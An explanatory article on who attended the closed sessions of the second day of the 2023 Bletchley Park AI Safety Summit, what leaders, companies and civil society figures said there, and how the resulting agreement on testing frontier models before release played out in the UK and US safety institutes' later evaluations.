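# The closed leaders' sessions at the 2023 Bletchley AI summit: who took part and what they agreed

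## The second day of the summit and the session for governments

On 2 November 2023 the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired two closed sessions on artificial intelligence (AI) at Bletchley Park. Only governments and international bodies took part in the first. Sunak met with US Vice President Kamala Harris, Italian Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and representatives of France, Germany and Australia. Singapore's Prime Minister, Lee Hsien Loong, joined by video, and Japan and South Korea were due to join by video too. It is unclear whether Canada attended. Britain named no Chinese participant, although China said afterwards that its delegate had attended a meeting at the summit that day.

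### A broad first day and a small second one

The sessions came at the end of the two-day AI Safety Summit. The UK government had called the summit to discuss "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose AI models, whose risks were least understood. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

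The first day was for all participants. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, opened and closed it, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists eight roundtables in between. Four dealt with risks: misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks, sudden leaps in capability, loss of human control, and harm to society through elections, bias, crime and inequality. The other four discussed what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do about them. People from different professions sat together. François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian innovation minister, told Hemmadi (2023), in *Champagne explores Canadian AI safety institute, touts country's role on 'transformative technology'*, that he had sat beside the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, an American research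 institute.

That day the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. (Press counts of 29 signatories include the EU.) They undertook to work together against "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most powerful models, as quoted in Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) describes a two-part plan to identify shared risks and build a scientific understanding of them, and to develop policies across countries to reduce them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* says developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the signatories only "encourage" them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

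The UK planned a much smaller second day, when Sunak would gather "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Donelan reconvened her foreign counterparts to agree next steps. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen (2023) headed her notes for Sunak's first session "AI safety priorities for 2024 and beyond" and her notes for his second "Concrete steps to make frontier AI safe". Companies, academics and civil society groups joined the second session.

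The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes notes on three other roundtables from that day. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, chaired one on priorities for international attention over the five years to 2028, where participants mostly discussed public services, medicine, trust and skills. Donelan chaired another on next steps. Some ministers there warned about deepfakes in the 2024 elections, and the notes include a call for countries to nominate advisers for Yoshua Bengio's report on the state of the science. Donelan and the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, led a third with the same title as the second, but its notes are almost entirely about benefits, from fraud detection and translation to diagnosing disease.

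Dowden and Sunak appear to have chaired separate meetings, though the evidence is indirect and their subjects were very close. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, announced the Prime Minister's first session as a discussion of international priorities for AI over the next five years. But the programme had Sunak's group and the ministers meeting at the same time, and the UK named Dowden alone as chair of his roundtable. Von der Leyen also came to Sunak's session with proposals on independent science, incident reporting and security alerts, none of which appear in Dowden's notes.

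### Who was in the first session

The list of who attended the session has to be pieced together from several texts, some more reliable than others. The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023) carried a report and a group photograph from the news agency AFP. The caption names Sunak, Harris, Meloni, von der Leyen, Guterres, Australia's Richard Marles, France's Bruno Le Maire and Germany's Robert Habeck. The photograph shows only that they were at Bletchley Park, not that they attended the session. AFP also reported that Harris, Meloni, von der Leyen and Guterres joined representatives of France, Germany and Australia for the five-year discussion. However, AFP wrote the report while the day was still under way, and its wording is close to the list that The National had printed in advance, so it may reflect the plan as much as the event.

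In a later Associated Press article, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Kinnard (2023) reported that Sunak had held a roundtable with politicians from the EU, the UN, Italy, Germany, France and Australia. Her list did not include the United States, though she covered Harris's attendance separately.

Participants' own offices are better sources. The United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in United Kingdom, 1-2 November* records that Guterres took part in both sessions, and describes their subjects in nearly the same words as von der Leyen. Lee wrote on Facebook of "our Leaders' session", in a post quoted by Singapore EDB (2023), the country's economic development agency. He did not specify which session he meant, but The National had listed Singapore for the first. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives less detail, reporting that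 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended the summit online on 2 November. The Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) places Champagne at Bletchley Park on both days.

In the table, "session" means that a source places the person in the talks among governments, and "day" means that the source places the person only at the summit on 2 November.

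| Government or body | Person | Attendance | Confirmed for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Rishi Sunak, Prime Minister (chair) | In person | Session | Kinnard |
| United States | Kamala Harris, Vice President | In person | Session | The Jordan Times |
| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen, Commission President | In person | Session | von der Leyen |
| United Nations | António Guterres, Secretary-General | In person | Session | United Nations |
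| Italy | Giorgia Meloni, Prime Minister | In person | Session | The Jordan Times |
| France | Bruno Le Maire, economy and finance minister | In person | Country for the session, Le Maire for the day | The Jordan Times |
| Germany | Robert Habeck, Vice-Chancellor | In person | Country for the session, Habeck for the day | The Jordan Times |
| Australia | Richard Marles, Deputy Prime Minister | In person | Country for the session, Marles for the day | The Jordan Times |
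| Singapore | Lee Hsien Loong, Prime Minister | By video | Session | Singapore EDB |
| Japan | Fumio Kishida, Prime Minister | By video | Day | Prime Minister's Office of Japan |
| South Korea | No name given (the president was Yoon Suk Yeol) | By video, as planned | Neither: advance list only | The National |
| Canada | François-Philippe Champagne, innovation minister | In person | Day | Government of Canada |

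Canada is missing from The National's advance list and from both agency reports, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement on testing new models before release, lists it among the governments whose "world leaders" had met that day. These records can both be right, because the statement came out of talks that included AI companies, and Canada may have joined only those talks.

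There is little reason to think that the "world leader" was Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. His government did not mention him in its account of the summit, and the Canadian quotation in the UK government's closing press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, came from Champagne. Trudeau did join the leaders' session of the follow-up summit in Seoul by video in May 2024, as the Prime Minister of Canada announced at the time. That appearance could easily be confused with Bletchley, because the Seoul participants referred to a "Bletchley Leaders' Session" and listed the same governments, including Canada, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024).

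The UN has the opposite mismatch, because Guterres attended both sessions but the UK left the UN out of the testing statement. The likely reason is that the UN has no power over AI developers comparable to the EU's. In the statement, governments accept a growing role in seeing that outsiders test the frontier models "developed within their countries", and a footnote extends "governments" to international organisations acting within their "legislative or executive competences". The EU fits that description because it makes binding law for its members.

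Several of the most powerful leaders sent someone else. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that Harris came but President Joe Biden did not, and another Taylor Wessing commentary listed French President Emmanuel Macron and German Chancellor Olaf Scholz among the "notable absences". Of the seven national leaders in the G7 group of rich democracies, only Sunak and Meloni attended in person. Downing Street disputed unfavourable claims about the summit that day, according to a press report reposted by Pusey (2024) in *Rishi's high-level summit*. The UK government's Chair's Summary accurately described the gathering as "world leaders and their deputies".

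### China's place on the second day

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, on 1 November, but he did not appear in any official handshake or group photograph on 2 November.

Journalists and officials described China's part in the summit differently. AFP reported that Britain had invited China for the first day but not to the "more sensitive discussions" on the second. Kinnard wrote that China "did not attend the second day", and quoted the UK's description of those present as countries "with shared values". Sunak avoided mentioning any exclusion. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), he praised China for signing the Declaration, then credited the testing agreement to "like-minded governments and AI companies". "Shared values" and "like-minded" both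 describe a group that Britain had picked, so they are compatible with AFP's blunter account.

But Kinnard's version needs correcting. On 3 November the Chinese science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting at the summit the day before. Reuters understood this to be the meeting that Sunak had chaired. The Japan Times (2023) ran the story, and the Indonesian business newspaper Kontan published a longer version, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, also placed Wu in the "closed-door government leaders' meetings".

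That may be a misreading. The word "ministerial" fits the roundtables that Dowden, Donelan and Cleverly were running better than a session attended by a vice president and two prime ministers, and the roundtables would have suited a vice minister's rank. Britain probably kept China out of Sunak's sessions and admitted Wu to one or more of the ministers' meetings, but nobody in a position to know has publicly confirmed this. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries, and the Chinese ministry told Reuters to ask the British about the arrangements.

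The only explanation for China's absence from inside the British government came from Dowden, who told Bloomberg TV on the first day that in some sessions like-minded countries would be working together, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Reuters speculated that Britain wanted to show a united front, that China did not back the agreement on testing, and that Wu was junior to the others present. The testing explanation is plausible, since governments agreed in that statement to cooperate with others that had "aligned interests", and to share test results where they could do so securely. Drafting such a text with China would have been hard two weeks after the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese ministry declined to say why it had not agreed to the proposal.

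Sunak also had critics at home. His predecessor Liz Truss had written to ask him to reconsider the invitation to China (Chatham House, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda*, 2023), and other British lawmakers objected to having China in meetings about sensitive technology. A week before the summit, he had answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers (Henshall and Gordon, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, 2023). Splitting the summit by day allowed him to engage China and still negotiate on testing among allies. When a journalist asked him at the closing news conference why China had been left out of the final day, he did not answer directly but said he had got the outcome he wanted.

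### What the leaders said

Von der Leyen's remarks are the fullest text for the first session. Her office marked them "as prepared", so she may have departed from them. She drew lessons from three older technologies. Physics had given the world both nuclear energy and the atomic bomb, and she concluded that AI needs a community of independent scientists with the resources to assess its risks and the freedom to speak out about them. From aviation she took the habit of reporting errors. Airlines and regulators publish incidents, investigate them and act on the recommendations, and she wanted safety standards for AI that are accepted worldwide in the same way. Her last example was cybersecurity, where organisations that share alerts quickly can stop an attack from spreading.

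These ideas rested on the premise that complex algorithms "can never be exhaustively tested". If that is right, checks before release are not enough, and developers must also act quickly on problems that appear once a model is in use. She told the second session that the first had already discussed these ideas, but that line was also in the prepared text, so it does not prove that the others discussed them.

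Guterres wanted AI governance to rest on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) reported that he counted more than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI, many of them overlapping, and called for global oversight to prevent gaps and contradictions between them. He asked for action on powerful models already released without enough safeguards, on longer-term damage to jobs and cultural diversity, and on inequality, of which he said, "This is not a risk; it's a reality." The UN would contribute through his new advisory body on AI, which was to give preliminary recommendations by the end of 2023. Neither UN account specifies the session in which he made these remarks.

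Harris told delegates about US work to help people distinguish genuine government content from AI-generated material and to prevent the use of discriminatory algorithms, according to her office. She had argued all week that such harms from existing AI needed attention. In a speech at the US embassy the day before, she had called for action on "the full spectrum" of risks and announced a US AI safety institute. Axios reported that the institute would put into practice the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

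For some of the others, the only record is the quotations that the UK gathered for its press release, which may not match what they said behind closed doors. Marles was the most pointed, warning that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Meloni called for "Algor-ethics", meaning ethics for algorithms. The German government gave Britain's new AI Safety Institute only cool support, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" of it.

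Lee said that AI systems must be "imbued with human context and human values", and welcomed Singapore's cooperation with the UK institute on safety testing. Kishida's office published no remarks, though the Japanese government welcomed the institute in the press release. South Korea is the only foreign government in the testing statement that the release does not quote. The release mentions Yoon's government only as co-host of the next summit, a short virtual one within six months.

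Sunak, Harris, Kishida, Lee, Yoon, Le Maire and Habeck had all left the posts they held at the time of the summit by mid-2025, so only Meloni, von der Leyen, Guterres and Marles could still have held theirs in December 2026.

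## The session with AI companies and civil society

Executives from ten AI companies and a few academics and civil society figures joined the governments for Sunak's second session. The UK named the companies but not their representatives, and its account of the outcome does not identify who said what. Two speakers published their remarks. Von der Leyen asked for binding rules on the most powerful models. Amba Kak, head of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warned in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023) that a handful of companies were gaining too much power over the economy and public life.

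### The ten companies

In the testing statement, the UK government listed leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI, Mistral AI and xAI. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called them "American Big Tech" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The label fits most of them, but Mistral is French and Google DeepMind is based in London. Mistral and xAI were less than a year old. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government listed seven developers that had published their safety policies the week before, and neither company was among them.

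The best evidence for who represented the companies is a group photograph from 2 November, which Getty Images published as *AI Safety Summit - Day Two* (2023). Sunak and seven other political figures stand in the front row. Ten people from nine of the companies are behind them, along with several academics and others.

| Company | Person in the photograph | Post in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Adam Selipsky | Chief executive |
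| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive |
| Google | James Manyika | Senior vice president |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Chief executive |
| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman | Chief executive, and co-founder |
| Meta | Nick Clegg | President of global affairs |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith | President |
| Mistral AI | Arthur Mensch | Chief executive |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Chief executive |
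| xAI | Nobody | Elon Musk, the founder, was at the summit |

The people in the photograph probably took part in the second session, because this mix of leaders, executives and academics matches that session and no other known meeting. The photograph is not proof, since it was posed and ministers were running three other roundtables that day. The press reports confirm only which companies attended. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2023), for example, placed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection at the meeting. Sunak spoke of bringing together the companies' chief executives, although Google, Meta and Microsoft appear to have sent other senior people.

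Musk or a colleague probably took part in the session, but the sources cited here do not confirm that Musk himself did. AFP reported in The Jordan Times that he attended both days of the summit, and another AFP report, in Business Recorder, listed him among the technology figures who joined government officials on the Thursday. The National reported beforehand that xAI's leaders would be in the session, and the testing statement lists xAI. Musk's public conversation with Sunak was a separate event at Lancaster House in London, after the summit had closed.

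Other industry figures are known only to have been at the summit. Martin mentioned Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. DailyAI (2023) reported that executives from IBM, Nvidia and the Chinese company Tencent attended, but none of those companies appears in the testing statement.

Little is known about what the executives said in the session. Amodei's speech on Anthropic's safety policy is public, but he gave it on the afternoon of 1 November. Suleyman spoke to reporters at Bletchley, according to *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023). He saw no evidence that models the size of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, could do catastrophic harm, and he opposed a pause in training larger ones. But he expected models up to 1,000 times larger within three or four years, and thought the industry would have to consider a pause "very seriously" within about five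 years.

At least three of the executives in the photograph had left their posts by December 2026. Suleyman moved to Microsoft in March 2024, Selipsky left Amazon Web Services in June 2024, and Clegg left Meta in early 2025.

### The academics and civil society figures

The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that academics and civil society representatives had joined the companies in Thursday's session, as planned. Kak's part is the best documented. Her institute published her remarks as an address to "government leaders and AI company executives" on the second day, and in them she referred to testing commitments that the Prime Minister had "just announced". This suggests that she spoke in Sunak's session rather than at one of the ministers' roundtables.

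The evidence for the others is again the photograph. It shows Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Mila AI institute in Quebec; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting head of the White House science office; Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures; and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The same reasoning as for the executives suggests that they probably took part.

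On the eve of the summit, Gina Neff (2023) wrote in *AI Safety Summit Diary* that she looked forward to having both Nelson and the Australian social scientist Genevieve Bell "in the room in Bletchley Park". She did not specify a session, and Getty's caption does not include Bell.

It also does not include Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist. Martin credited him with making the most powerful case for existential risk, in speeches and interviews before the summit, but did not say he was at Bletchley Park. It is unclear whether he attended the session.

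### Binding rules and concentrated power

Von der Leyen based her second set of remarks on four "pillars" from her remarks for the first session: independent science, common safety standards, incident reporting and shared alerts. She added that scientists would need public funding and access to the best supercomputers. As a start, she pointed to two EU machines, Lumi in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, which were already open to start-ups and testers. She also said the alerts would come from "trusted flaggers", a term EU law already used for vetted organisations that report illegal content online.

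She then told the companies that the more capable and risky a model was, the greater its developer's responsibility, and that she wanted this responsibility "embedded within your business model". But she did not think corporate responsibility was enough, because public authorities ultimately answer for citizens' safety. Those authorities therefore needed "binding principled rules" and the power to intervene when self-regulation failed. She compared such rules to motorway guardrails, which keep traffic on the road without blocking it.

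Her model was the EU's AI Act, then in final negotiations. A new European AI Office could oversee the most advanced models, contribute to testing standards, act on alerts and enforce common rules in all 27 member states. (The Commission set up the office in 2024.) She offered its cooperation to the new British and American safety institutes. Her approach differed from that of Sunak, the host, who wanted to understand AI fully before regulating it, according to Newsday.

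Kak was more concerned with who controls the industry than with the safety of individual models. She argued that a few companies had accumulated data, computing power, talent and capital through a business model based on surveillance, while regulators were slow to act. At the summit she kept hearing that larger models are more capable. If developers act on that belief, she said, they will need ever more of the resources that few companies control: chips from Nvidia, cloud computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and large private datasets. All three cloud companies were on the list for the session.

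She thought this concentration was bad for innovation, national security and equality, and worst of all for democracy. She also cited warnings from the heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Bank of England that the concentration was creating single points of failure in the financial system. She said governments had begun to respond. President Biden's new executive order on AI, for instance, asked the Federal Trade Commission to consider rules to protect competition.

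Kak's argument about why new companies would struggle to catch up does not by itself show that the summit made matters worse. That conclusion depends on a further claim she made to Perrigo, that if industry sets the tone, governments will write regulation that "further entrenches industry interests". Martin also took this danger seriously, noting that some people regard the big companies' calls for regulation as self-serving because new rules would make it harder for competitors to enter the market. But he thought governments could make no progress without the companies already investing billions, and that Britain had balanced the danger of industry influence against the need to involve those companies reasonably well.

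### Eight ideas for later summits

In the Chair's Summary, the UK government listed eight "more ambitious" ideas that participants agreed to revisit at the next summits, in South Korea and France. It attributed none of them to a speaker and drew them from both days, so the list cannot be read as a record of Sunak's second session. Some of the ideas, though, are similar to points that named people are known to have made.

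Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law or regulation, and participants agreed on the need for common international safety standards that scientists can measure. Von der Leyen and Kak argued for laws on 2 November, as the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, had the day before. She said the first day's roundtables had convinced her that "we need to regulate as fast as we can", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review*.

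The boldest idea was that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model to be dangerous until its developer proves it safe. They could apply this to then-current models, or only to those above a certain level of capability, which would have to pass through "gates" before release. Kak came close to this when she said that companies must not release AI systems widely without showing that they had dealt with the risks. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, reported from her roundtable on the first day that the burden of proof should stay with suppliers. It is hard to define what would count as proof. If von der Leyen was right that complex algorithms can never be tested exhaustively, no developer could meet a strict standard, and regulators would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

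A third suggestion was for governments to test models much earlier, even at the start of a training run. Participants also discussed tools for forecasting what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it. Early testing would matter most for models that a company uses internally and never releases, because a check before release would miss them. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told the University of Oxford (2023) that one achievement of the second day was recognising the need to monitor development as well as deployment. His comment links the idea to 2 November, although not necessarily to Sunak's session.

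Another idea was for governments to limit how often a machine may fail or surprise its users, provided that others can observe and reproduce the measurement. A further proposal was to test models in deployment as well as development, because some risks depend on where a model is used. AI in critical infrastructure, for example, should have an "infallible off-switch". Kak, who asked "safety for whom?", also wanted AI tested in the settings where people use it.

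The remaining three were topics more than policies. Participants debated open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. These models might be especially risky, but they might also help innovation and safety research. Jess Whittlestone, a delegate from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Perrigo that the summit had not left enough room for the subject. People in her discussions agreed that a simple choice between open and closed was unhelpful, but not on what should replace it. The last two topics were election interference, which Donelan's ministers also discussed on 2 November, and the fair sharing of AI's benefits and protection from its harms.

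Martin's account of the first day suggests why these ideas had to wait. He described a polite but fundamental disagreement among three groups: people who feared for humanity's existence, optimists such as LeCun and Clegg, and those he called "securo-pragmatists", including himself, who saw many separate problems that governments could manage one by one. A presumption that models are dangerous appeals mainly to people who share the first group's fears.

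### The dispute over access and secrecy

Kak told the session that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". The photograph shows ten people from companies but only five from universities, think tanks, campaigning research and philanthropy, one of whom, Schmidt, is a former chief executive of Google. Kak wanted people who represent the public interest to drive the discussion, and hoped that the meetings in South Korea and France would be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

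Before the summit began, more than 100 organisations called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to Sunak. Computer Weekly reported that unions and civil society groups objected to the exclusion of workers, the dominance of big technology companies and the focus on speculative future risks rather than existing harms. Van Huffelen wanted trade unions, "ordinary people" and more voices from the Global South at future summits. Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate for the non-profit REAL ML, asked why the civil society groups present were mostly American and British.

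Some participants thought the complaints went too far. Marietje Schaake, in *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, said she had met a wide variety of civil society representatives, and that the programme left plenty of room to discuss present harms such as discrimination and disinformation. Kak herself welcomed a late shift towards nearer-term risks. Martin conceded that the right people were "of course not" all there, since the subject concerns far more people than the hundred or so who came. But he saw a wide range of expert views from across the world, and argued that the alternative to this summit was no summit rather than a better one.

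Both sides may be right, because they were partly describing different meetings. Schaake was speaking about the whole summit, and Martin attended only the first day. Neither answered Kak's complaint, which was about the much smaller group that met the leaders.

UKTN's *AI Safety Summit: Four takeaways from Bletchley Park* reported that organisers confined journalists to a media centre in a separate building. Those who left without permission and a government chaperone risked being challenged by security staff or police. Reporters got a few short interviews and some off-the-record briefings. One prominent journalist compared the arrangements to those at an event run by the Chinese state.

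Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative on AI, replied that companies had faced "tough questions" in the roundtables. Companies may also have been more candid behind closed doors. Van Huffelen said they had admitted on the first day that they did not know exactly what their products were doing. The first day's chairs reported back on a livestream. For the second day, the UK government published notes on the three ministers' roundtables but not on either of Sunak's sessions.

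Even some of those admitted felt shut out. Marda told Perrigo that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Kak's remarks suggest the same, since she said Sunak had announced the companies' testing commitments before she began to speak.

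## The agreement on testing models before release

The participants in Sunak's second session accepted that frontier models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in that testing. But the testing statement contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. That promise appears only in Britain's own accounts of the day, with no terms given. In late 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on two models before release. Access still depended on each company's consent, and in 2025 Google gave the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

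### The wording of the statement

The statement is the chair's account of what the participants "recognised" and "acknowledged". Nobody signed it, and it sets no deadlines for companies, no terms of access and no penalties.

Developers have most of the responsibilities: designing and running safety tests, being transparent, and finding technical ways to reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities. Businesses that deploy the models and people who use them share responsibility for using them safely.

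Governments took on less. According to the UK government, they "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their own countries. A government could do this without testing anything itself, for instance by leaving the work to a university or a private laboratory. Governments would act under their existing laws, so the statement created no new powers. They would work with others that had "relevant capabilities", but only "as appropriate".

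The tests "should" take place before and after release and cover capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. The agreement does not list particular capabilities or set a threshold above which a model counts as too dangerous.

Governments also "plan" to invest in their own testing and research, "depending on their circumstances", which allows a government with little money or interest to do nothing. They "will plan" to share results with other countries where the model will be released, if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". The condition matters because a report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could itself help an attacker. The remaining plans are for staff secondments, joint research, common methods and, "in due course", common standards.

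Britain came closest to setting a deadline when it told its own new institute to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024.

### How Britain described the deal

Within a week, British officials had described the statement in several ways, some of which went further than its text. The closest description was in the press release, where the UK government announced a "plan for safety testing" and said governments would have a part in making sure that outsiders test frontier models. The statement supports both claims.

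In his closing speech Sunak called the deal a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. The phrase fairly describes a shared aim, but it suggests firmer obligations than the participants accepted. A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the technology department told MPs of a "joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested for safety", leaving out the earlier "should".

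The strongest claim is in the Chair's Summary, where the UK government wrote that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next models before their release. The testing statement does not require the state to lead. Later, the summary says more cautiously that countries committed to develop "appropriate state-led evaluation" depending on their circumstances.

According to the summary, the companies also agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next versions of their models. The summary welcomes their commitments to let the British institute test models before release, and Sunak thanked them for agreeing to deepen Britain's "privileged access". None of this is in the testing statement. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes executives from seven of the companies. All of them speak positively about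 the institute, but none mentions giving it an unreleased model. Kak responded in her remarks to "industry commitments to pre-deployment testing", so the companies probably did give some assurance, but exactly what they offered is not public.

### An American model released in Britain

The UK AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Its first partners were the new US AI Safety Institute and the government of Singapore. Its early tests were to cover misuse (for example, in cybercrime, biology and chemistry), harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and abilities that might let a model escape human control.

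The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Companies would share information with it voluntarily. The case for the institute was that most testing took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results, and that only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some national security threats.

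Suppose a company in California builds a model and plans to release it in Britain. Under the testing statement, the company tests the model and reduces the risks it finds. The US government makes sure that someone outside the company also tests it, before and after release, and may ask the British government to help. Britain can hope to receive the results because the model will be released there, but only if the US government thinks they are safe to share. Britain also keeps its existing powers to protect its citizens. If the tests reveal a serious danger, the company still decides whether to release the model.

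If a company refuses to let outsiders test its model before release, the statement provides no remedy. The US government can ask again or use any existing law that applies. The UK government can test the model once it is public, as anyone else can. Testing after release may be good enough for a model that runs on the company's own servers, where the company can change or withdraw it. It is much less useful for a model that people can download, because the company cannot recall the copies.

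### The case for binding rules

Kak welcomed independent testing before release. Her first objection was that the companies' voluntary consensus was "fragile" until lawmakers put it into national regulation. She asked why a developer would change a product in ways that hurt its profits, and wanted "real enforceable consequences" when tests revealed harms. She also doubted that evaluators would be independent in practice. They would need money, the right incentives, access to the models and legal protection for their work.

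The Labour Party, then in opposition, also called for binding regulation. In reply, Sunak told reporters that "legislation takes time, and we need to move faster", according to Data Center Dynamics. He added that "you need to know exactly what you're legislating for", and that even the people building AI were constantly surprised by what it could do. He left open later legislation, saying that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

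Sunak's argument is stronger against a law setting a safety standard than against one that only required companies to give government testers access to their models. In 2023 nobody could have written a sound legal standard for how safe a model must be, because the tests barely existed. Parliament would have needed to know much less to require access, since it could have done so without knowing what the testers would find. It would still have had to define which models the law covered and how much access was enough.

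During the campaign for the July 2024 general election, which Labour won, the party's Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, when Kyle was technology secretary, the government had delayed its plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach, according to TIME.

### The first year of testing

The UK AI Safety Institute reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. According to China Daily, people close to the AI companies told the Financial Times that the tests did not legally oblige the companies to change or delay a product, and urged the institute to work faster. Hogarth replied that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", and that the institute was putting this into practice.

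Politico reported that spring that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models before release. In its last major report before the election, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by such reports, according to Computer Weekly, and told the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed.

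The UK AI Safety Institute's own account was more positive than Politico's but does not contradict it. In the institute's *Our fourth progress report*, from May 2024, Hogarth wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies", but the only pre-release test he specified was of one frontier model, which he did not name. He described the Bletchley deal more modestly than Sunak had, as an agreement "to collaborate on safety evaluations".

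In May 2024, the governments that had backed the testing statement met again, mostly by video, at the AI Seoul Summit. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) acknowledges the testing statement by name, but it focuses on the science of safety and does not repeat that outsiders should test models before release. The governments wanted their technical methods to be compatible and hoped to build an international network. They listed sharing information about models among the steps they "may" take. The companies made their own promises in Seoul in a separate document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

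One of the first named cases came in June 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that the UK institute had tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart. This reversed the roles in the testing statement, since the British were testing an American company's model and passing on the findings. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the institute had probably received only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. That is a guess based on what Anthropic did not say, but the underlying worry is sound, because a tester with little time and few tools may miss abilities that users later find.

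In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute its own access to new models before and after release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*.

By November 2024 the UK institute had evaluated 16 models, some of them already public. It was working with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute's tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it could not publish all its results, which often contained sensitive material. They also welcomed a government plan to put the institute on a statutory footing.

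### What the joint tests found

The two institutes published their first joint test, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. Anthropic had released the model four weeks earlier, after receiving the institutes' findings. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and also tried to break its safeguards. In December they published a similar test of OpenAI's o1 that did not cover safeguards.

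The table compares each model's scores with those of the best older model tested alongside it. The figures for Claude come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and those for o1 come from the technical report by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

| Model | Test | Institute | Score | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
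| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Improving other AI models (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
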